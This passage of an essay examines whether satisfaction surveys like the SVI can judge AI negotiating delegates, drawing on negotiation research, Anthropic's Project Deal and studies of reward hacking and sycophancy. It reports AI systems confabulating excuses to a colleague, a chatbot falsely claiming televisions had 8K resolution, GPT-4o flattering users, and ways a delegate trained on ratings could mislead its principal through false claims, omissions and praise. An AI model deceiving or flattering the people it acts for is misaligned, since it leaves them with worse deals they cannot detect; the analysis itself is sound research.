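Novemsky and Schweitzer also tested how people react to news of other negotiators' results. They had 354 students bargain in pairs over a used truck. The experimenters then pretended they had forgotten to hand out the survey and had started the debriefing too early. They asked one pair in each room to reveal its price, which was usually $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the outcome and the process on two 11-point scales, and the researchers added the two ratings together.

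Buyers who had heard the high price averaged 12.9, compared with 11.8 for those who had heard the low one. Sellers showed the same gap in the other direction. Neither difference would quite be significant on a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, but both were in the direction the researchers had predicted.

One pair's price is weak evidence of how everyone else did, so these students had little reason to change their minds. Most would presumably dismiss the effect if someone explained it to them, but they would have to know about it first. Movius and Wilson, in *How We Feel about the Deal*, warn that people are generally less aware of their feelings than they might think, and that influences they don't notice may affect their judgements. A principal who thinks carefully about her contract may therefore never discount the remark that made her less satisfied with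 it.

Other comparisons should still count. If Mara finds out that the publisher pays another illustrator $3,000 for similar work, she learns something about the market and perhaps about how the publisher regards her. She may reasonably mind being treated as worth less than a colleague, even if she was content with $2,400 before she knew. If she merely envies a friend's lucky fee from a different client, she might be embarrassed by the feeling and set it aside. Which comparisons count depends on her own values, and an observer who called them all irrational would be substituting his values for hers.

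### What the publisher would have paid

People seem to react differently when they learn how much more they could have got from the other side. Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some also read what a friend had paid for a similar coin, the lowest price the seller would have accepted, or both. The table shows their average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 9.

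| | Seller's limit not mentioned | Seller would have taken $70 | Seller would have taken $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's price not mentioned | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.10 |
| Friend paid $100 | 7.31 | 6.63 | 3.83 |
| Friend paid $60 | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.80 |

Good news about the friend raised satisfaction, but good news about the seller did not. A buyer who learns that the seller would have taken $70 has captured $30 of a $40 surplus, an excellent result, yet people in this position were if anything less satisfied than people who knew nothing (the difference fell just short of significance). Both kinds of comparison still affected satisfaction when the researchers controlled for people's estimates of the coin's value, in case the comparisons had changed those estimates.

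Another study, with 155 students, tested whether buyers disliked doing better than the seller and found that they did not. Buyers were most satisfied when the seller made nothing on the sale (6.87), slightly less satisfied when the seller made $10 (6.08), and much less satisfied when the seller made $30, as much as the buyers did (3.62). The researchers think any mention of the seller's surplus reminds buyers of money they could have had.

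This is a problem for anyone who wants to inform Mara before asking for her verdict. Even if her $2,400 split the surplus evenly, and by "fair" she had meant an even split, she could feel let down by her delegate when she heard about the $3,000. She might well drop this reaction once she remembered her instruction, but an interviewer who recorded her answer right after she heard would probably miss the change.

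Some of the drop may also be a justified correction. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, a set of three studies by Larrick and Wu, shows that negotiators consistently underestimate the room between the two sides' limits, and so overestimate the share they have won. If principals make the same mistake, those who don't know the other side's limit will tend to be too pleased with their deals.

An independent benchmark may reduce the influence of incidental comparisons. In the last of their studies, Novemsky and Schweitzer had 202 airport passengers read the coin scenario with different endings. When no expert had appraised the coin, satisfaction averaged 5.94 if a friend had paid more and 3.31 if the friend had paid less. When an expert valued the coin at $120, the averages were closer, at 7.41 and 5.80. When the expert valued it at $45, they were 3.09 and 2.68, and the difference could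 have been due to chance. A reliable survey of illustrators' fees might likewise make Mara's satisfaction less sensitive to such comparisons, if her commission was ordinary enough for the survey's figures to apply.

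## Subjective value when someone else did the bargaining

In most of the experiments on satisfaction, people rated deals they had negotiated themselves or imagined negotiating. Mara only wrote one line of instructions and later received a contract. If her delegate's developer sends her the SVI, she will have to answer 16 questions about a conversation she took no part in.

Curhan and colleagues tell respondents to circle "NA" for any question that does not apply to their negotiation. A principal who was absent from the negotiation could circle it for many questions, or she could reinterpret the questions to fit her situation. Two principals who feel the same might therefore give very different answers.

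### Sixteen questions for someone who was not there

The table takes the questions in their usual order and assumes that Mara has read the contract but knows little else about the negotiation.

| Question | What she has to go on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefit of the terms | The contract | Yes |
| 2. Balance with the publisher's result | The contract and a guess about the publisher | Mostly |
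| 3. Having lost or given in | The contract, though only the delegate could give in | Mostly |
| 4. Fit with outside standards | The contract and whatever standards she can look up | Yes |
| 5. Loss of face | What the delegate said in her name, if she knows | Only with the transcript |
| 6. Acting on her principles | Her one line of instructions, or the delegate's conduct | Changes its subject |
| 7. Competence as a negotiator | Her choice of delegate and her instructions | Changes its subject |
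| 8. Behaving appropriately | As for question 6 | Changes its subject |
| 9. Whether the publisher took account of her wishes | The terms | Ambiguous |
| 10. Whether the publisher listened | Almost nothing | Ambiguous |
| 11. Fairness of the process | Almost nothing | Only with the transcript |
| 12. Ease of agreeing | Her own effort, which was close to nil | Changes its subject |
| 13. Impression of the publisher | The terms and any earlier dealings | Ambiguous |
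| 14. Trust in the publisher | As for question 13 | Ambiguous |
| 15. Satisfaction with the relationship | As for question 13 | Partly |
| 16. Foundation for working together | As for question 13 | Partly |

The questions about the outcome are the least affected when someone else does the bargaining. Mara can judge whether the terms benefit her and fit normal practice just as well as if she had bargained herself. She may even judge them better, because a negotiator who conceded too early has a motive to call the result normal. But comparing her result with the publisher's is harder for her than for someone who took part in the talks.

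The questions about the self concern her own conduct, but she did hardly anything. Taken literally, question 6 is about whether typing a single sentence was in keeping with her principles, and nearly everyone would answer 7. If she reads it as being about the delegate's behaviour, she needs to know what the delegate did. For question 7, the most sensible answer is probably 4, meaning the negotiation made her feel neither more nor less competent.

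Circling NA avoids these puzzles but changes the score. In the earlier example, where Mara bargained for herself, her 16 answers averaged 5.56. Leaving out the four about the self, which were her highest, lowers the average to 5.42, even though her feelings haven't changed. The same omission would raise the average of someone who felt bad about her own conduct.

The answers to questions 9 and 10 now depend on both whether the delegate passes on Mara's concerns and whether the publisher's editor takes account of them. Suppose the delegate mentions half of her concerns and the editor takes account of 80 per cent of those. The deal then reflects 40 per cent of her concerns. It would reflect the same share if the delegate had mentioned all of them and the editor had taken account of only 40 per cent. Mara might answer 3 in either case, and the developer couldn't tell from that answer whether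 its own product was at fault.

A transcript would help the principal to answer, but she would be answering from what she had read, without having taken part in the negotiation. She might see that the editor was patient with her delegate and still not feel that anybody had listened to her.

A high answer to Question 12 is easy to misread. Reaching agreement took Mara no effort because she did none of the bargaining. If she had answered 7 instead of 4 in the earlier example, her process score would have risen from 5.0 to 5.75. The increase would reflect the convenience of having a delegate, which is a real benefit, but not how the publisher behaved.

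If the publisher also uses a delegate, "your counterpart" could mean the editor, the company or its software. Mara may find the software courteous and the editor brusque, and she will be working with the editor.

The SVI also has no questions about the party Mara relied on most, her own delegate. Curhan and colleagues wrote the inventory for people who negotiated for themselves, so it doesn't measure whether she trusts the delegate or thinks it did its job.

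### When equal scores do not mean equal feelings

A developer might want to know whether people are happier when a delegate bargains for them than when they bargain for themselves. Comparing the two groups' average SVI scores can show this only if people who feel the same way can be expected to give the same answers, whichever group they are in. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance.

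A simple model of one question is

answer = a + b × feeling

Here "feeling" is how good someone feels about something, such as the process, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The constant a is the typical answer of a person with average feelings, and b is how much the answer rises when the feeling improves by one standard deviation.

Researchers usually test for invariance in stages. They check first that the same questions belong together in both groups, then that each question has the same b in both, and finally that each has the same a. If the values of b differ, a one-point difference in scores may reflect a large difference in feeling in one group and a small one in the other. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal values of a. Researchers test for equal values by forcing them to be equal in the model and seeing whether it then fits the answers noticeably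 worse.

Suppose that for question 12, a is 4.5 and b is 1 among people who bargained for themselves, while a is 6 and b is 0.2 among absent principals, nearly all of whom found agreement easy. Even if the two groups feel the same about the process, the principals will score 1.5 points higher on this question and almost 0.4 points higher on the process part. A company could then advertise that its delegates make negotiations more pleasant when they only make them shorter for the customer. The low b also means that a principal with serious doubts about the process would give nearly the same answer as one with none.

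These figures are invented, but the original study shows how much could change. Among Curhan and colleagues' respondents, question 12 had a factor loading of .708, which is roughly its correlation with the feeling that the process questions all measure. That feeling therefore accounted for about half of the variation in answers to question 12. The respondents had negotiated for themselves, so we can't infer from this figure what the loading would be for people who had not.

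Comparing two versions of a delegate is safer, because none of the respondents were at the negotiation. But the two groups may still differ in what they know. If one version sends principals the transcript and the other sends only the terms, the second group has to guess whether the process was fair.

A developer could instead rewrite the questions. "Did your delegate behave according to your principles and values?" would come closer to measuring endorsement than any question in the original questionnaire, because the principal would be judging the delegate's conduct by her own standards. But this would be a new questionnaire, and researchers would have to establish from scratch that it is reliable and predicts behaviour.

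### Clients and their lawyers

Researchers have asked clients how they felt about having lawyers negotiate for them. Lind, MacCoun and Hensler (1990), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, interviewed people involved in personal-injury cases in three American state courts. Some cases had gone to trial or to court-annexed arbitration, a simpler hearing run by the court. Others had ended in a judicial settlement conference, where a judge helps the sides settle, or in a bilateral settlement, which the two sides reach alone. Bilateral settlement is closest to Mara's situation, because lawyers usually do the negotiating.

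The litigants' satisfaction with the outcome had little to do with the objective outcome, the cost or the delay. It depended largely on whether the procedure seemed fair and on how the outcome and costs compared with their expectations. They thought trials and arbitration were fairer than bilateral settlement, apparently because they believed their case received more respect in a hearing. They were less satisfied with the outcomes of settlement conferences than with those of bilateral settlements, because conference outcomes more often fell below their expectations.

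A weak link between money and satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that represented people can't tell good terms from bad, because the amount they receive is a crude measure of how well the case went. Someone who receives $12,000 for a claim worth $20,000 has done worse than someone who receives $6,000 for a claim worth $5,000, and should be less happy. Unless a study allows for the strength of each claim, it will find only a weak link even among perfectly informed litigants.

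The findings on procedure are more useful for judging the SVI. Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989), in *Perception of Justice*, describe interviews with 286 plaintiffs and defendants in counties in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. Those who thought their own lawyers trustworthy and competent also tended to think well of the procedures and the courts. A large part of what clients feel about a case may therefore concern their representative. The SVI has no question about the representative, but Mara might still give the publisher high marks because she likes her delegate.

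*Clients' Evaluations of Lawyers*, which uses a national telephone survey, similarly found that clients' satisfaction with their lawyer depended most on how fair they thought the procedure was and how the lawyer dealt with them, and less on the outcome. Judging lawyers this way is reasonable up to a point, since clients see how a lawyer treats them but usually can't see what another lawyer would have won. A lawyer's manner may also be a fair clue to skill, if the lawyers who explain a case clearly are the ones who prepared it. Manner is a poorer clue to a language model's skill, because a model can write a clear and considerate message about a bad deal.

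People do not necessarily mind being absent from the bargaining. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports the preferences of 413 civil litigants in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party has control, particularly one in which an attorney speaks for them, and least liked procedures in which they would speak freely with the other party. A lawsuit is more hostile than a commission for some drawings, and these litigants gave their preferences shortly after their cases had been filed. Still, some principals may be pleased with the process because they did not have to take part in it. The litigants interviewed in 1989, however, also wanted some control over the handling and outcome of their cases.

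People do complain when their representatives serve them badly. Elizabeth Burch and Margaret Williams surveyed more than 200 plaintiffs in mass torts, in which large numbers of people sue over the same product. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Plaintiffs in Mass Tort Cases Not Happy With Their Lawyers*, 64 per cent were dissatisfied with their experience of their attorney, and half did not feel they could trust the attorney. Burch and Williams write that lawyers did little for the clients they had "stockpiled". People with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, so the true share could be lower. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that absent principals are always content. These clients apparently noticed neglect, which is visible in unanswered calls and letters, but a weak settlement is much harder to notice.

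### Whose anger it is

Suppose Mara's delegate got her the $2,400 by pretending to be furious at a first offer of $1,800. If Mara had done this herself, she might have felt bad afterwards and given lower ratings on the questions about the self. It is less clear how she would feel about a program pretending for her.

Research on feigned anger has mostly looked at its targets, but Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* examines the people who express it. In one of its five studies, pairs of participants negotiated over a software package by instant message. The researchers told some buyers that their company had found anger effective and others that it preferred a neutral tone. Buyers could earn up to $2.50 extra if the seller's ratings showed that they had conveyed the right emotion. Of the 37 buyers told to be angry, 11 earned nothing extra, compared with 3 of the 28 told to stay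 neutral. A few of the 11 may have tried to sound angry and failed, but Jang and Bottom see the pattern as reluctance.

A second study estimated how much people dislike the tactic. In it, 125 students chose repeatedly between imaginary negotiations that differed in the tone of the messages and the number of points they would earn. Their choices implied that sending an angry message was as bad as losing 26,839 points, and receiving one as bad as losing 11,472. No negotiation was worth more than 15,000 points, so the higher figure extrapolates well beyond the choices the students faced. It is clearer that they disliked sending an angry message more than receiving one, since the margins of error for the two estimates do not overlap.

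A principal with a delegate does neither. Whether the discomfort disappears depends on its source, and Jang and Bottom's last study offers some clues. They asked 300 people who negotiate at work about sending angry messages they did not mean. Discomfort was the only clearly significant predictor of concerns about the tactic, ahead of doubts about its ethics or effectiveness. Some participants said the tactic damages relationships or looks unprofessional. One said they would feel "off" for the rest of the negotiation because they were not "being real". If a program writes the message, Mara need not worry about being insincere herself, but she still has to worry about the relationship because the message carries her name.

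The evidence is mixed on whether feigning anger lowers a negotiator's own subjective value. Hunsaker, in *Anger and Moral Emotions in Negotiation*, reports that strategic anger lowered the overall subjective value of the people who expressed it in three studies, and that guilt explained part of the effect in two of them. Jang and Bottom asked 110 people to recall a past negotiation and complete the SVI. Feigned anger did not predict their scores (a standardised coefficient of .07), but genuine anger predicted much lower ones (−.60). The two results may be compatible. People in the recall study had chosen whether to feign anger, and those who would have felt guilty probably didn't do it. Most participants also reported no feigned anger, so there was little variation in it to relate to SVI scores.

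None of these experiments had a principal whose agent used the tactic, so they can only suggest what to expect. If Mara had ordered the delegate to act furious, she could feel guilty about giving that order. If she had only asked for a fair fee, she might blame the delegate instead, which no SVI question measures. If she never found out about the tactic, she could truthfully say that she had behaved well and give herself the top score. Her self score might then be higher than if she had bargained honestly but clumsily for herself.

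The principal's absence weakens the one part of the questionnaire that deals with principles and values. Unlike someone who bargains for herself, an absent principal doesn't know whether her side lied. She may give a high score out of ignorance, but she would need to know about any lies to endorse the deal on reflection.

The tactic can also harm Mara without her knowing why. In the software study, anger won the buyers no extra concessions. Sellers who thought the buyer angrier also thought the buyer less benevolent, and sellers who thought the buyer less benevolent put less effort into the project. The estimated effect is small, since a rise in perceived anger from 0 to 8, the full range of the scale, would have lowered the chance of a good product by only about 4 percentage points through this route. But if an editor reacted to Mara's delegate in the same way, Mara would notice only that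 the editor didn't commission her again.

### Anthropic's office marketplace

Studies of lawyers' clients and angry negotiators give indirect evidence about AI delegates. Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in Project Deal, an office marketplace it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026, by asking people about deals that language models had made for them.

Each of the 69 employees had a budget of $100. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

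Only one of the four markets was real. All its agents were Opus models, and they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants could see two of the markets on the company's messaging system, but they didn't know which market was real or how the four differed. Anthropic showed them their results from all four and asked for their opinions before telling them. They therefore had reason to take every market seriously, although they had not yet received any of the goods.

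Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that it did not randomise which deals took place, so the price effects may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

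The participants' opinions differed much less. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .378). Anthropic also asked them to rank the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 participants who had Opus once and Haiku once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set.

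Anthropic concludes that the disadvantage was "imperceptible to the participants", but its experiment was too small to establish this. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* goes further, stating in a heading that the losers "had no clue they were losing". If participants really could not tell, satisfaction would be useless for detecting a weak delegate. The table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals, derived from Anthropic's p-values and, for the ranking, from the counts.

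| Advantage of the stronger model | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deals per person | 2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Extra price as a seller | $2.68 | $0.26 to $5.10 |
| Saving as a buyer | $2.45 | $0.48 to $4.42 |
| Extra satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.217 | −0.27 to 0.70 |
| Share who ranked its set higher | 61% | 42% to 76% |

The satisfaction interval is derived from the p-value of .378, which corresponds to an estimate 0.88 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.217 / 0.88, or about 0.25, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The true difference could be zero, but it could also be 0.7 points, which would be a considerable gap between two versions of a product.

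The ranking is equally inconclusive. Suppose that 60.7 per cent of all such people really would prefer the Opus set, as 17 of these 28 did. The number of people needed to detect this preference in four studies out of five, using the usual 5 per cent test, is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.607 × 0.393)) / (0.607 − 0.5)]² ≈ 170

A study with 28 people would detect this effect only about one time in six, so a null result was likely even if participants could tell the difference to this extent.

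The almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06, are less decisive than they look, because Anthropic's scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer. People whose weak agents sold too cheaply might then answer 3, and people whose weak agents paid too much might answer 5. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 4, as if everyone had thought the deals fair. Even if the scale always put unfairness to the respondent at the same end, answers from people who thought a deal unfair to themselves could cancel out answers from people who thought it unfair to the other party.

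The results limit how good a guide satisfaction can have been. An observer who saw only the rankings, and guessed that each person's preferred set was the Opus one, would have been right 61 per cent of the time, with a probable upper limit of about 76 per cent. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, which Mara will never be able to do. Someone with a single contract and no alternative to compare it with should do worse.

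The 11 who preferred the Haiku set were not necessarily mistaken. They were comparing different items, and a person may prefer getting a book he wants to saving $5 on a lamp he doesn't. In the real market, one agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned. A low price would not make that a good purchase for him, and a survey limited to price and fairness might not show why.

Anthropic's other findings are about the service as a whole. Participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, most said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such an agent. These are encouraging answers from people who had seen their own deals, but the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and had $100 of the company's money to spend. Anthropic also designed and analysed the study, and it has a commercial interest in showing that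 its agents work and that its better model is worth having. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached the ranking question and 52 finished the survey.

Anthropic did not use the SVI. Its questions about satisfaction and fairness overlap mainly with the outcome part and with question 11, so we cannot tell from the answers how people felt about their own conduct or about the colleagues on the other side. Those feelings could have been worth studying among people who work together. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. A principal who gave such instructions may have annoyed a colleague without getting a better price.

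Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated. The outing went ahead and nobody seems to have minded, but the agent had told a colleague something untrue in its principal's name. If the principal had filled in the SVI without reading the messages, they would have sincerely answered 7 to question 8, and that answer would have been worthless as evidence.

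### When the agents answer

Experiments with real principals are slow and expensive, but language models can negotiate with each other thousands of times overnight. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition between autonomous negotiating agents. According to a blog post by dgallitelli, the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations, and warmth was consistently associated with better results.

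People could not have filled in a questionnaire after each of so many negotiations, so subjective-value scores for all of them would have to come from the models. A model can answer the 16 questions with plausible numbers, and these may be useful. If a model playing the editor gives Mara's delegate a 2 for listening, a human editor might well have found the delegate irritating too. Researchers could check this by asking some human editors to rate the same transcripts.

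The scores still wouldn't be Mara's. The model that plays the editor is rating Mara's delegate as a counterpart, so at best it predicts the editor's feelings. The model that acts for Mara was present throughout and can answer every question about its own conduct, but it would be assessing its own work from one line of instructions. That line doesn't cover the charity poster or whether she minds a third round of revisions. If those would make her reject the deal, the model can rate the negotiation 7 out of 7 on every question and Mara can still wish it hadn't signed.

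## What happens when a delegate is rewarded for satisfaction

A developer that has collected SVI scores from thousands of principals will probably want to use them to improve its delegate. It could train the model to produce deals and reports that earn high scores, or test several versions and release the one whose principals are happiest. Either way, the scores would then shape what the delegate does as well as describe how people feel.

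Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies his warning to cases where people use a metric to improve a system, until further improvement on the metric is useless or harmful.

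In the mildest case, nobody has to do anything wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, and both are normally distributed, then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

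Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, delegates that score two points above the mean are, on average, only one point better than the mean in quality. The developer gets less quality than the score suggested but has still chosen a better delegate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something worse. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers to please the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one that a smaller model rated highest, the large model's score followed the curve

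R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. For this method, d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n), which is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The experiment shows that choosing among outputs can cause this decline without any further training. But it measured quality by another program's prediction of what people prefer. A delegate that did well on that measure might still strike deals that its principals would reject on reflection.

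Researchers have since tried to work out when the damage occurs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which effect occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart, assuming that the gap between the two is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that the kind of effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare. The SVI's top mark of 7 doesn't keep the gap small, because Mara could give a 7 to a contract with a clause that later costs her $20,000.

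### Raising the score without improving the deal

When the SVI was designed, there was no reason to plan for a respondent who depends on someone else for both her expectations and her knowledge of what happened. Mara's delegate can tell her what to expect beforehand and then write the only account of the deal she reads. Estate agents are often in a similar position, but they aren't retrained on thousands of customer ratings. If training makes high-scoring messages more common, the delegate can mislead her without intending to, because it will adopt whatever wording raises scores, whether or not it is true.

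Lowering Mara's expectations is probably the easiest way for the delegate to raise her score. In the toy model of satisfaction used earlier, she gives a 4 when the fee matches what she expected and one point more for every $200 above that. If she expects $2,600, a fee of $2,400 scores 3. But suppose the delegate tells her before the talks that publishers are paying about $2,000 for such work this year. The same $2,400 now scores 6. To earn a 6 by bargaining, the delegate would have had to get $3,000, the most the publisher was willing to pay. If the claim about $2,000 is true, Mara is better off knowing it, but training on her score rewards a false claim just as much.

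The delegate can also leave out options it passed up. Suppose the publisher had offered $2,200 with one round of revisions, which Mara would have preferred if each round costs her more than $100. She may wonder whether the delegate chose badly if it mentions this offer, but not if it writes only "I secured $2,400." Even good news can be risky to report, since buyers in Novemsky and Schweitzer's research were no happier after learning they had captured most of the surplus. A delegate trained on ratings might therefore never mention what the other side would have paid, even after an excellent deal. Such omissions are hard to penalise because every useful summary leaves something out.

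Praise affects the answers to different questions. The delegate might write, "You were right to put the relationship first. Most illustrators push too hard and lose the client." Suppose this raised Mara's answers about her principles, competence and behaviour from those in the worked example of the SVI to 7, and left the rest unchanged. Her overall average would rise by 0.25, as much as if an extra $200 had raised all four of her answers about the outcome by a full point. Praise may also make her less likely to question the deal, because she now thinks of it as the result of her own good judgement.

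If the delegate can choose whom to negotiate with, it may favour people who are easy to deal with. Suppose one editor is charming and pays $2,400, while another argues over every clause but would eventually pay $2,900. Eight of the SVI's 16 questions concern the process and the relationship. If Mara hears about the arguments and marks the second editor two points lower on all eight, her overall average falls by one point. To make up for that, each of her four outcome answers would have to be four points higher. The scale ends at 7, so this is impossible if she would have given the charming editor's deal a 5 on each. A pleasant editor may be worth $500 to Mara, who did ask for a lasting relationship, but the delegate would be making that trade because the questionnaire weights its questions equally, and she never agreed to that weighting.

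A delegate rewarded for satisfaction also has reason to settle quickly. Doing so avoids a quarrel that might upset her and the risk of returning with no deal. People tend to be less satisfied when the other side accepts immediately, but the delegate can avoid telling her how quickly the publisher accepted.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially through flattery or agreement. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

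According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

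User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of users' positive signals. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

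Experiments confirm that people tend to reward flattery. In one study from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those who got the flattering model rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. On a scale from 1 to 7, they also felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. If Mara's delegate fell out with her editor and told Mara she was in the right, she might rate the delegate highly and never send the apology that would have won her another commission.

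More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 200 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss topics such as a four-day working week. One version was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be agreeable to different degrees. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. The two agreeable versions scored no higher than the latter, which already agreed with users a great deal. A developer might therefore gain little by making a typical model more flattering, but one who chose between these versions on satisfaction alone would reject the most accurate one.

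Naveed and Fain didn't vary agreement separately from warmth, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its honesty. A delegate that broke bad news kindly might lose fewer points. In their second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the finished emails were about equally good in every group.

### Ratings on the spot and regret later

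The most relevant experiment for a developer thinking of rewarding satisfaction is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise customers on purchases. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. During training, another language model played the customers and rated the advice. When it rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, ratings rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, although none did.

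Theorists had suggested in 2024 that feedback from users who can't fully observe an assistant's actions might teach it to deceive them, and this experiment produced such deception. The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. They tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. The measure of real value ran from −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement to 1 for the cheapest one that did.

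| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots equally well on the spot. Those ratings still correlated somewhat with real value for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = .47). This is what Goodhart's law predicts, although a non-significant result does not prove that the correlation is zero. The chatbots were small models by today's standards, and the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements.

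A real shopper finds out about the missing feature when she switches on the television, but Mara may never find out that her publisher would have paid $3,000, so asking her again six months later might not help. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how people rate an AI's help when they don't discover a problem. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left value judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

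The pattern changed when users expressed regret. Some had sent personal messages written by Claude and later said things like "it wasn't me", and their conversations had far fewer positive ratings than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs through the conversation still gave above-average ratings, and most of them showed no sign of regret. A bad rating therefore seems to depend on the user noticing that something is wrong.

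This evidence is observational, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select among Claude's answers, and the proportion of worrying ones changed little. Rewarding more than immediate approval may therefore avoid some of the harm.

### Evidence from negotiation

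All these results come from conversations in which the model gives advice or feedback. A delegate like Mara's has more control than a shopping adviser because it signs for her, while a shopper still decides what to buy. The negotiation studies below did not test rewarding delegates for their principals' satisfaction, but they show why other signs of success can mislead.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases, but they achieved only 66.2 per cent of the possible surplus after delay costs, compared with 96.4 per cent for the theoretical benchmark. They took about three rounds to agree, while the benchmark took 1.25. Settling faster would have been better here, so a quick agreement isn't in itself a sign that a delegate has given in.

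*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison of people and language models in bargaining games with several players. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted. People conceded less and were refused more often, but groups of either kind achieved about the same total surplus. One would expect cautious offers from a delegate rewarded for pleasant negotiations, but these models evidently made them without that reward. The total surplus also doesn't show how the money was divided. If Mara's delegate asks for $2,400 when she would have asked for $3,000, the publisher keeps the other $600 and the surplus is the same.

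### What would keep the score informative

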